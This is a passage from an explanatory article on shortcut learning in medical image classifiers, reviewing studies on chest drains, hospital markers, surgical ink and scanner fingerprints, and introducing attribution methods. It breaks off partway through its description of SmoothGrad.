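# Finding spurious shortcuts in medical image models with per-example attributions and concept tests

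## What a shortcut is and why a good test score can hide it

A medical image classifier takes a scan and returns a score for a disease. Developers fit it to thousands of scans with known labels, and the fitting procedure favours any feature of the images that separates the sick from the healthy. Sometimes such a feature has no diagnostic value, and researchers call it a shortcut when the model uses it. *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2023) gives two examples from intensive care, chest tubes and the markers on portable radiographs. A model that uses a shortcut can still score well on the usual tests.

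### From pixels to a prediction

A chest radiograph enters the model as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The model, a deep neural network, passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The numbers a layer produces for one image are called its activations. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which most of the layers form a "backbone" that turns the scan into a list of features, and a final prediction layer computes a weighted sum of those features.

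The total is the class score, or logit. Suppose the list had only two features, with activations 2.0 and 0.5. If the prediction layer gave them weights of 1.5 and −1.0 and added a constant of −1.0, the logit would be 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z) for a logit z, converts this into a number between 0 and 1, here 0.82. If the clinic sets its threshold at 0.5, the prediction is "disease present". Real networks combine hundreds or thousands of unnamed features.

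Training adjusts all the model's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss compares the output with the label, and in ordinary training it doesn't measure which part of the image the model used. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) shows that if an irrelevant part of the image, z, predicts the label, y, about as well as the whole image, x, does on the training data, a model that computes only g(z), a function of z, can reach about the same loss as one that uses the anatomy.

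### What the tests measure

Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly. Medical papers more often report the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to give higher scores to patients without the disease.

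The source of the test patients matters a great deal. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* distinguishes internal validation, on unseen images from the same dataset as the training images, from external validation, on images from elsewhere. Developers usually make the internal test set by splitting their data at random, and Pathak and colleagues point out that a random split keeps the same biases in both parts. A hospital marker that correlates with disease in the training set will therefore do so in the test set too.

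External tests are harder to pass. The orthopaedic guide cites a systematic review of deep learning models in which almost a quarter of the studies reported a fall of more than 0.10 on outside data, and *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found an average AUC drop of 0.12 across the models it tested. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six models, all of which did worse on independent data, and it lists differences in patients, disease prevalence and image features among the reasons. An external drop is therefore a good reason to look for a shortcut, but it isn't proof of one. A model that relies on a shortcut can also pass an external test, because the second hospital may have the same practices as the first.

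### Two hundred patients and a chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and that shows up on the radiograph. Take an invented dataset of 200 patients:

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 5 | 95 | 100 |

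The rule "drain means disease" is right for 80 + 95 = 175 of the 200 patients, an accuracy of 87.5%. Its AUC is also 0.875. In a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient, the probability that only the sick patient has a drain is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the probability of a tie is 0.23. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875. If the patients were split at random into training and test halves, the rule would get the same scores on both, apart from sampling error.

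But the rule misses all 20 patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain. They need the diagnosis most because nobody has treated them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues note in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) that an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign. In an emergency department where only 10 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain so far, the rule's accuracy falls to (10 + 95)/200 = 52.5%. If the external test instead uses a ward that treats patients as the first hospital did, accuracy is 87.5% again.

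Worst-group accuracy exposes the failure without testing at another hospital. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide the data by every combination of label and suspect attribute and look at the group with the lowest accuracy. The drain table has four such groups. The rule scores 100% on patients with both disease and a drain and on patients with neither, but 0% on patients with only one, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

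Their own experiments show a milder form of the same gap. In one, they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds so that bird and background usually matched. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to predict hair colour and the suspect attribute was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy did not reveal the gap, because it was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if somebody has already identified the attribute and labelled it in the test images.

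Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that a model learns to use the drain, even though the lung is visible, because ordinary training fits its scores to the rate of disease in each group. In the invented data, 80 of the 85 patients with a drain have the disease, so the odds of disease are 16 to 1 in favour. Only 20 of the 115 patients without a drain have it, so the odds are 4.75 to 1 against. A model that fits these data well starts from those odds and then adjusts for what the lungs look like. For a patient without a drain, the signs in the lung have to favour disease by more than 4.75 to 1 before the score passes 0.5. For a patient with a drain, they have to count against disease by more than 16 to 1 before the score falls below 0.5. This behaviour is correct by the standard of the training data, so more training on the same data does not remove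 it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this pattern in a real network for a public collection of chest radiographs, where 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung also had a drain. A radiologist who reviewed the errors saw that many of the missed cases had no drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 0.77 is well above chance, the network had evidently learned something about lungs as well, and real models usually rely on a shortcut only partly.

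Kina and Petersen deliberately made the problem more severe by training a network on images in which three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and three quarters of the others had none. They tested it separately on images where drain and disease agreed and on images where they disagreed. The AUC was 0.995 on the first set and 0.226 on the second. In the second set, the network usually scored a healthy lung with a drain higher than a collapsed lung without one. Two foundation models, large image models that other groups had already trained on other data, did better but had the same fault, with AUCs of about 0.9 on the first set and about 0.6 on the second. Because the researchers built in the imbalance, used a test set of 100 images and took the drain labels from a second model, these results give an idea of how bad a drain shortcut can get but don't show how common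 it is in clinical products.

### Defining the shortcut

A shortcut is a feature the model uses that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Until someone has shown that the model uses it, the feature is only a cue, meaning anything in the image that a model might use.

Here, a model "uses" a cue, or relies on it, if changing the cue alone would change the model's output. Encoding is a weaker condition, met whenever someone can read the cue from the model's internal activations. Glocker and colleagues stress that the prediction layer does not have to use information that is present there.

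The field has no agreed definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three current kinds of definition: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that is brittle under small adversarial changes. The paper adds a fourth, based on cases where two features conflict, which can be applied to the drain rule. Each pair of patients scores 1 if the model gives both the same output and 0 if not, minus 1 if their diagnoses match and 0 if they don't. The drain rule scores 0 − 1 = −1 on pairs with the same diagnosis but different drain status, and 1 − 0 = +1 on pairs with the same drain status but different diagnoses. The "shortcut bias" is half the difference between the two averages, (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the largest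 value possible. A model that tracked the disease perfectly would score 0 on both kinds of pair and have no bias.

Shortcuts differ from ordinary overfitting, which the internal test catches. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classify decision rules by which tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on images that differ systematically from them. The intended solution works on all three. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it passed a test with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the positions changed.

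A confounder is a variable that influences both the image and the label, and it exists in the data even if no one trains a model. The hospital is the standard example because it determines both the marker on the film and which patients are scanned there. A pneumonia model cited by Geirhos and colleagues exploited this link. If a model ignores the marker, the confounder is still present but there is no shortcut. A shortcut can also exist without a confounder, as with the drain, which doctors insert because of the disease. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that researchers describe the same phenomenon as shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders or "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its handler.

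Bias against a patient group is a difference in performance between groups, and a shortcut is one possible cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. Drains were not equally common in the two sexes. The gap was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001) but not with drains balanced (p > 0.1), so the drain shortcut probably accounts for much of it. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues studied a skin model that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. They varied how much information about age the network encoded and found no significant relation between that and the unfairness (p = 0.07), so their test gave no sign that an age shortcut caused the bias.

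### Two hard cases

The definition depends mainly on the phrase "not evidence of the disease", which fits the drain imperfectly. A radiologist who sees a drain will reasonably suspect that the patient has, or had, a collapsed lung. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that, in statistics, a correlation is spurious when it arises by chance or through a third variable. The link between collapsed lungs and drains arises in neither way. But the drain is evidence of treatment, so somebody has already made the diagnosis, and a model that repeats that diagnosis adds nothing. The drain would be the right feature for a different task, such as sorting an archive into treated and untreated patients.

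So the same feature can be a shortcut for one purpose and a sound basis for another. Bell and Wang found that research papers also use different criteria for what counts as a shortcut. Of 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, only 12 used a causal definition. The others judged a correlation by whether it generalises (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or would be used by a human (53), with some papers in more than one group.

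Age is a harder case because it affects the whole radiograph and many diseases become more common with it, so a model that raises its score for an older patient may be doing what a good doctor does. Brown and colleagues therefore argue against calling every use of age a shortcut. They reserve the word for an effect of the attribute that does not considerably improve performance but does affect fairness, and they let the user decide what "considerably" means. One of their experiments shows that a legitimate predictor can still make a model less fair. In a public set of chest radiographs, patients with fluid around the lungs were about three years older on average than patients without. The researchers dropped older patients without fluid and younger patients with it until the gap was 11.2 years. The mean AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, but the differences in error rates between ages became much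 worse.

One workable way to apply the definition is to check whether the cue carries information about the disease in the patients the clinic needs an answer for, at the time it needs one. The drain doesn't, because those patients don't have one yet. Age does, to the extent that its link with the disease in the training data matches the link in the clinic. If the link is stronger in the training data, the excess is a shortcut. Someone who knows the clinic has to make this judgement, because no test on the model can.

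### The inference behind the workflow

The part that tests on the model can address is reliance. Practitioners usually start with attribution maps, which give each pixel or region of one image a score for its contribution to one output. If the high scores keep falling on, say, a drain, they form the hypothesis that the model uses drains. They then collect example images with and without a drain, find the direction in a layer's activation space that separates the two sets, and check whether the class output rises as activations move in that direction. Finally they change the cue itself and watch the output. The conclusion that the model relies on the cue rests on five premises:

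1. The attribution map shows what the output depends on.
2. The person reading the map can see the cue and name it.
3. The example images isolate that cue, so that the two sets do not also differ in something else.
4. A response along the concept direction means that the model relies on the cue.
5. The output changes when the cue alone changes.

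## Documented shortcuts in clinical images

Some of the cues behind the documented shortcuts come from the imaging site, such as a hospital's markers or a scanner's processing. Others come from treatment, such as a chest drain or the marks doctors draw on the skin before surgery, or from how a clinic sorts its patients. The rest come from the patient, whose age, sex or race can affect an image in ways unrelated to the disease. A cue's visibility matters as much as its origin, because a person reading an attribution map can name only the cues they can see.

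| Cue | How it gets into the image | Can a reader see it? | Model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Side markers, scanner settings, file processing | The markers, but little else | Research |
| Chest drain | Treatment of the disease | Yes | Research |
| Scanner and urgency of the order | Clinics send different patients to different machines | Rarely | Research |
| Surgical ink, scale bars | Doctors draw on the skin; cameras overlay a ruler | Yes | Product sold in Europe |
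| Contrast and sharpness | Equipment and image processing | Hardly, in a single image | Research |
| Race, diet | The patient's body, or a link with the clinic | No | Research |
| Individual scanner of one model | Sensor faults and electrical noise | Partly | Research |

The strength of the evidence varies too. Some researchers only trained a second model to recognise the cue, which shows only that the images contain it. Others compared a disease model's results on patients with and without the cue, or varied how strongly the cue was correlated with disease in the training data. The skin studies come closest to meeting the definition of reliance, because they added the cue to images of the same lesions and recorded the new output.

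### Hospitals and their markers

The pneumonia model that Geirhos and colleagues cite comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so staff brought a portable scanner to them. The labels also differed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

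With a gap this large, the hospital's name predicts pneumonia well. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC equals (1 + the share of sick patients it flags − the share of healthy patients it flags)/2. Applied to all the NIH and Mount Sinai images, the rule "Mount Sinai means pneumonia" flags 91.5% of the images with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without, so its AUC is (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857. On just the test images, the researchers got an AUC of 0.861 using only the hospital.

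A network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained on one hospital had scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own patients, so pooling the data added almost nothing within either hospital. The high pooled figure came from pairs that compared a Mount Sinai patient with an NIH patient. In Indiana, the pooled network scored 0.815, no worse than the single-hospital networks did there (0.756 and 0.725), so the drop from 0.931 is mainly due to the inflated internal figure. All three Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there had pneumonia.

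These results alone do not prove that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker in general, and 59.7% of their images showed consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), compared with 4.2% at NIH. A network that looked only at lungs would also have given Mount Sinai's images higher scores. To separate the two explanations, the researchers drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

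| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on the internal ones. As the difference between the rates grew, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell, whichever hospital had the higher rate. The uncertainty ranges for the Indiana figures overlap, but the gap between internal and external results was significant in all four unbalanced groups. This is good evidence that the networks relied on hospital identity, although it doesn't show which image feature they used to identify the hospital.

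Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. They divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and mapped how strongly each region indicated NIH. The map highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But on average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. So many regions counted as evidence that the researchers had to subtract the map's average to make the tokens stand out on individual images. Covering the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital.

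The maps came from the network that identifies hospitals. Nobody mapped the pneumonia network or tested whether removing a metal marker from an image changed its score, so the evidence does not establish the common claim that the pneumonia network relies on these markers.

The same problem can occur inside one hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers saw how the scans differed only when they inspected them by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours and distinctive text labels.

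### Traces of care

A radiologist found the drain shortcut by reviewing errors, and the main evidence for it was the gap in AUC between patients with and without a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found that 90% of positive results were correct when a drain was present, compared with 60% when there was none. They then tried to find the pattern without a radiologist. They used the k-means algorithm to cluster the images of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. Someone still had to look at the clusters and recognise how they differed, and the method did not produce a useful split on a second dataset, which contained bone radiographs.

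The researchers did not edit any drains out of the images, so they could only infer the model's reliance on drains from the gap in AUC. Patients with drains may have had larger lung collapses, which are easier to see. The labels for those images were also more reliable, which by itself would raise the measured AUC. Kina and Petersen's later test makes these explanations less convincing as a full account, at least for the network they trained. That network fell below chance on images where a drain was present without the disease or the disease without a drain, which should not happen if it used only the lungs.

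Most traces of care are less visible in an image than a drain. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. Each image came with 5 facts about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 about the hospital's processes, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order. The paper's models predicted all 19 facts from the image better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The AUC for predicting fracture from the image was 0.78. A model given only the hospital-process facts, without any image, predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89.

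To test whether the fracture model depended on such facts, the team changed which images were in the test set without altering the images themselves. They paired each image showing a fracture with one showing no fracture, taken from a patient who was as similar as possible on the recorded facts. After this matching, the scanner and the patient's age carry little information about fracture, so the model's performance drops if it relied on them instead of detecting the broken bone.

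| How the team chose the fracture-free images | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Same on all patient facts | 0.67 |
| Same on all patient and hospital facts | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching could also have made the task harder by selecting healthy patients with older, frailer hips, but this is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because the AUC hardly moved when the team matched for age and sex. The model evidently relied on the matched variables as a group, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. An audit that matched only for age and sex would have missed the problem.

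The model was also weak. The researchers used a network already trained on everyday photographs to turn each radiograph into 2,048 features, then condensed those into 10 numbers and fitted a simple classifier. The scanner was the largest source of variation between the images, so the 10 numbers would retain much more information about the scanner than about a thin fracture line. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the matching test on a stronger hip fracture model from Adelaide, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. This test was less strict, because the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide model's developers had trained it on about twice as many images, with a higher share of fractures, and had cropped each image to the hip joint at high resolution. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a different fault in this model, which detected 90.0% of subtle fractures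 compared with 98.1% of fractures overall.

Later papers have described the hip study's finding imprecisely. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software for detecting shortcuts, lists the study as a case where scanner identity predicted fracture labels with perfect accuracy, but the perfect accuracy was in recognising the scanner.

This reliance can do harm even if the model stays accurate. A doctor who knows that the patient is 85 and has just fallen will combine those facts with the model's score. If the score already reflects the patient's age and fall, the doctor counts them twice. The researchers simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the image score and the patient facts as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.01).

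### Ink and scale bars

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a surgical ink, before removing it. *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Fink and Toberer, 2019) tested how the ink affects a melanoma network approved as a medical device in Europe. The study used images of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) in three versions: without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out.

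| Version | Benign moles called melanoma | Melanomas detected |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| Ink | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

The network classified 91 of the 130 images as benign without ink, and at least 42 of those as melanoma when ink was present. Because the lesions were the same, differences between patients cannot explain the change, and this is about as direct as evidence of reliance gets in clinical images. The cropped images add a little uncertainty because the network did better on them than on the images that had never had ink. Cropping must have helped in some other way too, perhaps by removing distracting skin around the mole.

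Winkler and colleagues also used heat maps to link the blue markings to the false alarms. They suspected that ink had been more common on melanomas than on benign moles in the training images, which is plausible because doctors mark the lesions they intend to cut out. Ink on a harmless mole may lead to unnecessary surgery, whereas the drain shortcut can cause a model to miss a collapsed lung when no drain is present.

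In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and Fink superimposed several designs of scale bar on images that had none and tested the product Moleanalyzer-pro on them. The bars made no significant difference to the share of melanomas the network detected. But with each of four designs, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared was between 0% (it called every benign mole a melanoma) and 43.9%.

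Only two of the scale bar designs significantly reduced the AUC, which was 0.953 without a bar. With the other designs, the network could apparently still rank melanomas above moles fairly well, but the bar pushed so many scores over the fixed threshold that the diagnosis became useless. An audit that reported only the AUC could have missed this. The researchers advised keeping scale bars out of images meant for the network unless the developer has taken specific measures against the effect.

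### COVID-19 and the look of a radiograph

Some cues are spread over the whole image, so they can't be cropped out as ink can. These cues were a particular problem in the pandemic, when many developers took their COVID-19 radiographs from one collection and their comparison images from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) point out that several studies used children aged one to five as the comparison group, although the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40. A network could have separated those groups by the size of the rib cage.

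The researchers used images of other kinds of pneumonia for comparison, and cropped every image to the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows. They first trained a network on COVID-19 cases from a German hospital and pneumonia cases from NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from others. They then trained a second network on COVID-19 and pneumonia cases from the same Spanish region, where one team had prepared all the files. Its AUC was 0.96 on images from familiar sources and 0.63 on images from unfamiliar ones, so sharing a region reduced the problem somewhat but did not remove it. The researchers later retrained the first network on images from additional hospitals and made attribution maps to see whether it now relied on signs of disease, but the maps were inconclusive.

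Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for differences in contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing. An earlier audit by DeGrave and colleagues had found that COVID-19 models used the lead markers at the edge of the film. Cropping an image to the lungs removes those markers but not the differences in contrast and sharpness, which are also present inside the lungs.

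The researchers built detectors that each responded to a single cue and not to disease. For the contrast detector, they randomly split 46,894 normal radiographs into two halves and altered the contrast of one half. Since no patient had an abnormal finding, a network could tell the halves apart only by contrast. They made a sharpness detector in the same way. Before using the detectors, they checked them on a COVID-19 dataset from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, whose positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals in the same months. Neither detector should be able to separate those cases, and both scored close to chance, with AUCs of 0.48 for contrast and 0.56 for sharpness. When the researchers deliberately added the relevant cue to one group, both detectors separated the groups perfectly.

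On COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, the contrast detector separated patients with COVID-19 from the others with an AUC of 0.81, and the sharpness detector reached 0.84. On three datasets that medical professionals assembled, the detectors' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The team then trained ordinary COVID-19 models on COVIDx and the Henry Ford dataset. The COVIDx model's AUC fell from 1.00 on its own test set to between 0.57 and 0.61 on outside data. The Henry Ford model had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and between 0.75 and 0.79 on outside data.

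This shows that the cue was in the data and that the model trained on those data failed elsewhere, but not that contrast and sharpness caused the failure. The detector reached only 0.84, which cannot account for the model's 1.00, so COVIDx probably contained other differences too. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether changing an image's contrast would change the COVID-19 model's output, which would have settled the question for contrast.

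The same cues also appeared in a mixture of real radiographs and artificial ones from an image generator, where the contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05. That separates the two groups as well as an AUC of 0.95 would, with the order reversed. If a developer used artificial images to fill one class of a training set, a model could learn to tell real images from artificial ones.

Invisible cues can also lie in the region a doctor would examine. *Mask of Truth* (2025) hid different parts of medical images from networks and compared the networks' AUCs. These gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest radiographs but no sign of one for glaucoma, an eye disease that specialists diagnose from photographs of the retina. *Mask of Truth* warns that a network may still be using the wrong feature within the right region, and an attribution map highlighting that region would look reassuring.

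### Race, and a taste for beer

Networks can detect some information about patients in medical images that people cannot. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC on radiographs was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high on data from other hospitals. Obvious proxies did not explain the result; body-mass index, for instance, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered out much of the fine or coarse detail in the images.

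The researchers trained these networks to predict race, so the experiment does not show that any disease model uses it. The finding still matters for detecting shortcuts, because an auditor looking at an attribution map from such a network would have no visible feature to name.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks on knee radiographs to predict whether a person avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American collection of more than 25,000 knee radiographs from several clinics.

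A network that recognises the clinic and the patient's sex from a knee radiograph can make a fair guess about whether the patient drinks beer. The image doesn't show what people drink, but diet varies with region, sex and background, and radiographs contain traces of all of these. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026), a critique of the language people use about AI, therefore seems to go too far in saying the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. According to ZME Science, the team's networks identified the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. An earlier conference paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), reported over 95% for the clinic. Accuracy can be misleading when one group is much larger than the rest, because always guessing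 that group would also score well, but 98% across several clinics is hard to dismiss.

The networks probably combined several cues, and the study did not isolate them. Removing one cue at a time may not help much. Hill told ZME Science that when the researchers prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn the year in which a radiograph was taken. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the attribution maps as spurious, so they offered no protection either.

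The beer network would be easy to reject because its conclusion is implausible. If the same network had predicted future knee pain with an AUC of 0.73, the result would have looked like a modest discovery, even though the same cues could have produced it.

### Two scanners of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (June 2026), Bender, Knopp and colleagues tested whether a hospital group could avoid problems caused by different scanners by buying the same scanner model everywhere. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound waves that the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light, to map blood and its oxygen content. The study used calf images from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Doctors had scanned them on two machines of the same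 commercial model.

The team first looked for the shortcut in the hardware. Measurements in a water tank and in patients showed that machines of this model differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the membrane on the probe. One of the two machines used on patients had broken sensors that left streaks in the image. The researchers wrote a five-step correction for such faults, which made the images from the two machines look much more alike, but a network could still tell the two machines' images apart with an AUC of 1.0. On patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, its AUC was 0.98 with data from all six laser wavelengths and 0.74 with only one.

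They then tested whether a network that diagnoses the disease would use the machine as a cue. They varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data, measured by the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two are unrelated. If two machines each scanned 100 people and half of all the people were ill, a phi of 0.5 or −0.5 would mean that 75 of the ill people were scanned on one machine and 25 on the other.

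A network trained with a phi of −0.5 did well on test data with the same link between machine and illness or a stronger one, but its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. It tended to classify people as ill if they had been on the first machine and healthy if they had been on the second. A network trained with a phi of 0 gave stable results on every test set. The bias was already noticeable at 0.25, a split of roughly 62 to 38, which could easily arise if one clinic sees sicker patients than another. At the extreme of 1, the networks based their predictions entirely on the machine.

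As in the pneumonia experiment, the researchers changed the training data rather than individual images, and the effect grew step by step as the link got stronger. This is strong evidence that the networks relied on the machine, and the attribution maps were consistent with it. For networks trained without the link, the maps highlighted the central tissue, where one would expect signs of disease. With a stronger link, the maps shifted to the area above the skin and to noisy regions deep in the leg. With the strongest link, they showed an arc that matched a known pattern of electrical noise, which the researchers could interpret because they had already studied the hardware.

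Bender and colleagues suggest that the networks used the shortcut because it was easy. They recognised the machine perfectly but diagnosed the disease with an AUC of only about 0.77. The same imbalance in the data might do less damage where the disease is easier to see or the machines are harder to tell apart. The machine also left a stronger trace in the images than the patient's sex, which *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) had already reported as a shortcut in this type of imaging.

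An important weakness of this result is that the two machines were different versions of the same model, only one of which had European approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the versions rather than the individual machines. The team has not yet repeated the experiment with identical versions.

### Products and research models

Of these cases, only the ink and scale-bar studies tested a diagnostic product that clinics could buy. Those studies date from 2019 and 2021, and the manufacturer may have retrained its network since, so they do not establish how the current version behaves. The photoacoustic scanner is a commercial device, but the networks that diagnosed artery disease from its images were experimental. The pneumonia, collapsed lung, hip fracture, COVID-19, race and knee models were all research models, including some deliberately designed to fail.

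This imbalance is weak evidence of how common shortcuts are in products, because few people check for them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of papers published between 2010 and 2024, found that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

Outsiders also have fewer ways to examine a product. A hospital could repeat the ink test with only pairs of images and the product's scores, and the matching test from the hip study if it kept good records of scanners, departments and orders. But the best evidence on hospitals and individual scanners came from retraining the model many times on rearranged data, which usually only the manufacturer can do.

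## What an attribution for a single image says

Attribution maps helped in some of these investigations and not in others. The term covers a family of quite different calculations.

An attribution describes how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to a model's output, compared with an alternative image. The output is usually one logit, such as the score for pneumonia. The alternative may be the same image with one pixel slightly brighter or a patch painted over, or it may be an entirely black image. Two methods can produce different maps for the same model and image and both be correct, because they use different alternatives.

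### Gradients and a marker they miss

Take an invented model with two inputs, the opacity of the lung, o, and the brightness of a marker in the corner, m, both between 0 and 1. Its score is

f = o + 4·min(m, 0.5)

The score rises with the marker's brightness up to 0.5 and is flat after that. For an image with o = 0.6 and m = 1, the score is 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6. Without the marker it would be 0.6, so this model relies heavily on the marker.

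The simplest attribution is the plain gradient. It gives pixel i of image x the value ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the class score S changes as that pixel gets brighter. Here the gradient is 1 for the opacity and 0 for the marker, because at m = 1 the marker is already past the point where more brightness changes the score, which researchers call saturation. A slightly dimmer marker would not change the score either, but the zero gradient misleads a reader who wants to know what would happen without the marker.

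SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N copies of the image with random noise g added to each:

SmoothGrad = (1/N) Σ ∂S(x + g)/∂x

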